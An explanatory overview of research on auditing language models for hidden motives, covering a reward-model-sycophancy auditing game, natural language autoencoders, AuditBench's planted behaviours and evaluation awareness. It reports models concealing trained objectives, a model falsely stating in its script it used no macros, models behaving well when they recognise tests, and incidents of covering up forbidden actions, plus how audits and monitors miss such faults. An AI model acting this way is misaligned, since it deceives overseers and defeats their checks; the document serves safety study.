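Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the model, describe its two stages of training. In the first, the model read synthetic documents about a made-up University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, which score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. In the second stage, the model learned to act on 47 of the 52 and to conceal that it was doing so.

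Training had never rewarded the other five preferences, so they could be used to test what the model had learned. If it had learned only 47 separate habits, it would not be expected to exploit these five. Marks and colleagues found that it also exploited preferences outside the 47, so it seems to have learned the general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using a mixture of conversations, sparse autoencoders and data searches. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

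Access to the training data made a large difference. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors who won the game with interpretability tools in earlier experiments did so by using them to trace the behaviour back to the data that had caused it. When Bricken and colleagues had AI agents play the game, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training text included the documents about the fake study. It may have worked mainly by helping the agents find those documents. When developers audit a real model, there may be no document that reveals the behaviour.

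### Reading the motive from activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore played the game again with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English, and trained it only on generic text. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the team chose because it didn't know about the game. The agent won if its final report established that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited known errors in reward models, and not if it only listed those behaviours.

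Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known bias of reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, which the NLA's training text never mentioned.

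The name must have come from the model's own weights, because the part of the NLA that writes descriptions starts as a copy of the model under study. This copy had also been trained on text about the fake study, so its descriptions may sometimes include information from that training that was not in the activation. This hardly matters to an auditor, since developers can always start from a copy of the model they are investigating, but it matters more for the claim that the description reports what the model was computing at that moment.

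The team also made two choices that benefited from knowing the answer. They read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this model had located a feature for reward-model bias. The text from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits but never reward models. The team also changed the grading rules because they thought the original ones gave too little credit for evidence from activations, which seems reasonable. But auditors of a new model wouldn't know which layer to read, so 12% to 15% may be too high for them.

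Repeating the audit would be of limited help. If each run has a 13% chance of success and the runs are independent, 20 runs have a 94% chance of producing at least one correct report. But on average about 17 of the 20 reports would miss the motive, and developers who didn't already know the motive would have to work out which ones.

Agents that could search all the training data also won more often with an NLA. Agents did better still when they could search only the text from the first stage. With the full data, they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stage and searched mostly there. With only the first-stage text, they searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately.

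### Fifty-six models with hidden habits

Testing a method on one model can't show whether it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country.

For each behaviour, the team made four models. They planted the behaviour either with example conversations or with synthetic documents, and then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. One method, supervised fine-tuning, has the model imitate good answers. The other, KTO, learns from answers marked as good or bad, and it worked better:

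| How the team planted the behaviour | Confessions before this training | Confessions after KTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Example conversations | about 9% | about 1% |
| Synthetic documents | about 51% | about 2% |

An AI agent then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. After each one, it could name up to ten suspected behaviours, and it succeeded if any was right. With ten guesses, an agent could succeed by listing common kinds of misbehaviour without finding anything. The comparison between sets of tools is still fair, because the agent had ten guesses with every set.

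An agent that could only converse with the model succeeded about 37% of the time. The best tools raised this to more than 50%. They had a second model write many varied prompts, ran them all on the model being tested, and gave the agent the replies, without using the tested model's internals.

One of these tools has the target model write the user's side of a conversation. The agent used it to expose a model that praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it but behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent asked for messages from various kinds of user, the model wrote some in which the user worked at Anthropic, because its training conversations had contained such users. The agent sent these messages back and saw the model's behaviour change.

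Tools that read activations had mixed results. The best were activation oracles, which answer questions about an activation. In one group of models, they beat plain conversation on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and they found the opposition to AI regulation 88% of the time, compared with 0% for conversation. Sparse autoencoders helped less, but they also gave useful clues about the opposition to regulation. When a model answered generic questions, some of its most active features concerned AI governance and safety policy, which gave the agent topics to ask about.

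Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by checking whether its output contained enough evidence to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent. The agent might use a good tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation, follow a false lead, or see the hidden behaviour and dismiss it as incidental. A method's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help in an audit.

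These results are compatible with the success of NLAs in the auditing game because the two tests have different goals. The goal in AuditBench is to find out what a model does, which varied prompts are good at revealing, while the goal in the game is to find out why the model does it. NLAs helped agents connect the odd behaviours to one motive, but did not significantly increase the number of behaviours they found. The game is the more relevant test for the mechanism gap, but it used only one model.

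### Behaviours that nobody planted

Methods that succeed on planted behaviours may not work as well on behaviours that arise by accident. In AuditBench, models that learned a behaviour from documents were much easier to audit than models that learned it from conversations, and models trained with KTO were harder to audit than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. If deliberate ways of planting the same behaviour differ this much, behaviours that arise by accident could differ more.

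Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to put into words, whereas a motive that arose by accident might not correspond to any familiar word. The model in the auditing game was trained on documents that gave its motive a name and a supposed history. The Jacobian lens lists words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, it showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another trained to write malicious code.

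The methods have helped to explain several unintended behaviours. NLA descriptions led Anthropic to the faulty training examples that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer English prompts in Russian. Opus 4.6 also tended to keep writing a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations kept giving 24. Anthropic suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers, and the descriptions helped trace the behaviour to its training data.

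A third case comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are stored shortcuts for a series of commands. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. Anyone who read the script could see that the line was false. The descriptions added a motive by presenting the line as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's text mentioned no grader.

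The first two cases are more convincing than the third, because training data can confirm where a habit came from but not what a model intended. In all three, the investigators started from something odd they could already see, so none shows that the methods would find a behaviour that had left no trace in the output.

### Models that recognise a test

In an audit before release, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Developers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". Some models mention it in their reasoning, but a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

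In one run of Anthropic's blackmail test, Opus 4.6 declined to threaten the engineer and wrote nothing about being tested. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from Claude's replies in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description did. Two of the researchers judged 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model 97% of the time.

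| Transcripts of Opus 4.6 | Share with signs of awareness |
| --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal use of Claude for coding | 4% |
| Ordinary use of claude.ai | under 1% |

The 4% is 2 of 50 transcripts, and in both, people were discussing how to design tests. The share exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested.

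A transcript counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so errors add up. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. The low rate on ordinary use suggests that such errors are much rarer, at most about one in 5,000. But the percentages don't measure the model's degree of belief, and they would change with the number of tokens.

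The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than Claude mentioned it in writing, probably because it sampled only 50 tokens from a reply that runs to thousands. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified may have little to do with safety. The descriptions sometimes named the benchmark, so Claude may have recognised a familiar set of problems.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so the team checked whether the readings changed when they should. They compared tests with ordinary use, as in the table. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Signs of awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several changes were too small to distinguish from noise.

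For the remaining check, the team steered Claude along a direction that separates a prompt stating that Claude is being tested from a similar prompt without that statement. In six tests, steering towards awareness raised the readings and steering away lowered them. But the team added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, which weakens this evidence because the NLA might report the direction even if the model made no use of it. The realistic prompts avoid this problem because they change only the input.

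Asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test would be simpler, but the model could work out the answer from the whole transcript, including clues it hadn't put together at the time, and it might not answer honestly.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters for safety only if the model acts on it. The July 2026 experiments with the Jacobian lens give some evidence that models do. During Anthropic's tests, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model hadn't written. When the researchers removed the corresponding directions from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it hadn't shown before.

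The natural interpretation is that the model had behaved well partly because it represented the situation as unreal. Another possibility is that removing the directions damaged the model's judgement in general, since they also affect reasoning unrelated to tests. Removing unrelated directions of the same strength would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, the model's good behaviour in the original test is weaker evidence that it will behave well in real use than it first appeared.

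Newer models recognise tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the company's figures for its automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made.

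| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures are not comparable with those for Opus 4.6, because the method is different and the standard is stricter. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how often awareness of being tested shapes a choice but gives little or no estimate of whether it makes the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. If a model did this, its awareness of a test would not affect the result.

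The estimated rate of misbehaviour in real use depends on how many cases occurred when the model was aware of being tested. Suppose that in an audit of 1,000 transcripts, the model misbehaves in 10 and is aware of being tested in 430. If awareness has no effect, the best estimate for real use is 1%. If all 10 cases come from the 570 transcripts without awareness, the estimate rises to about 1.8%. The increase is small, but the higher estimate assumes that the two groups contain similar situations. If the model recognises nearly all the tests that offer a chance to do serious harm, the remaining transcripts reveal almost nothing about how it behaves in those situations.

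### What an outside evaluator could check

Anthropic relies partly on such audits to estimate the risk from its own models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. One of the four supporting claims rests on the company's alignment assessment. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

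METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions. A review based only on the report can check whether Anthropic's argument follows from the evidence presented, but checking whether a reading of the model's activations was accurate would require access to the model or at least to the underlying data.

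In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence about Opus 4.6 clearly, though METR wanted more analysis in some places. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but doubted one step in the reasoning because it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates research.

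### How much understanding is enough

Researchers disagree about how much of a model's mechanism they need to understand. The most ambitious programme aims to reverse-engineer networks completely. The overview *Reverse engineering* estimates that 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it, and says it targets the worst case, in which a model might be actively hiding something. The argument for this aim is that a partial explanation could leave out a harmful backup pathway that was inactive in every test. Complete reverse engineering is hard because even an account of a single token may have to include hundreds of thousands of neurons.

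Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer has this as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that the team now chooses problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well and that its skills give it an advantage in solving, and measures progress by results on concrete tasks. The team had already started moving in this direction because sparse autoencoders performed disappointingly on practical tasks.

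Their leading example is Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to be less aware of being tested. It is a good example because steering requires so little understanding of the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found a suitable direction by comparing activations from two sets of prompts, without needing to know how the model recognises a test. But they also can't be sure what else the direction changes.

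Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar shift. The team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying models at different levels of abstraction (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative in both Claude and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why the model acted as it did. Lindsey also wants to predict how training will shape a model's behaviour, since alignment training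 often carries over poorly to new situations.

Both teams justify their work as a way to find and explain faults. Neither promises to show that a model has none, and some critics doubt that any method of examining a model's internals can. The essay *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues this, and the results on planted behaviours support it. When a method finds no fault, the model may have none, or the method may have missed it. A method may also miss more faults once developers train a model against it, as happened with monitors of written reasoning.

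How much reassurance a clean audit gives depends on how many hidden behaviours the audit would have caught. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and their audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches a fraction *d* of such behaviours, the chance that one remains after a clean result is

0.1(1 − *d*) / (0.1(1 − *d*) + 0.9).

| Share of hidden behaviours caught | Chance that one remains after a clean audit |
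| --- | --- |
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first two rows roughly match the success rates of agents with an NLA in the auditing game and of the best tools in AuditBench. At those rates, a clean audit lowers the estimated risk by less than half. Repeating the audit lowers it further only if different runs catch different behaviours. In AuditBench, some combinations of model and tool failed every time, so more clean runs with those combinations would add no evidence.
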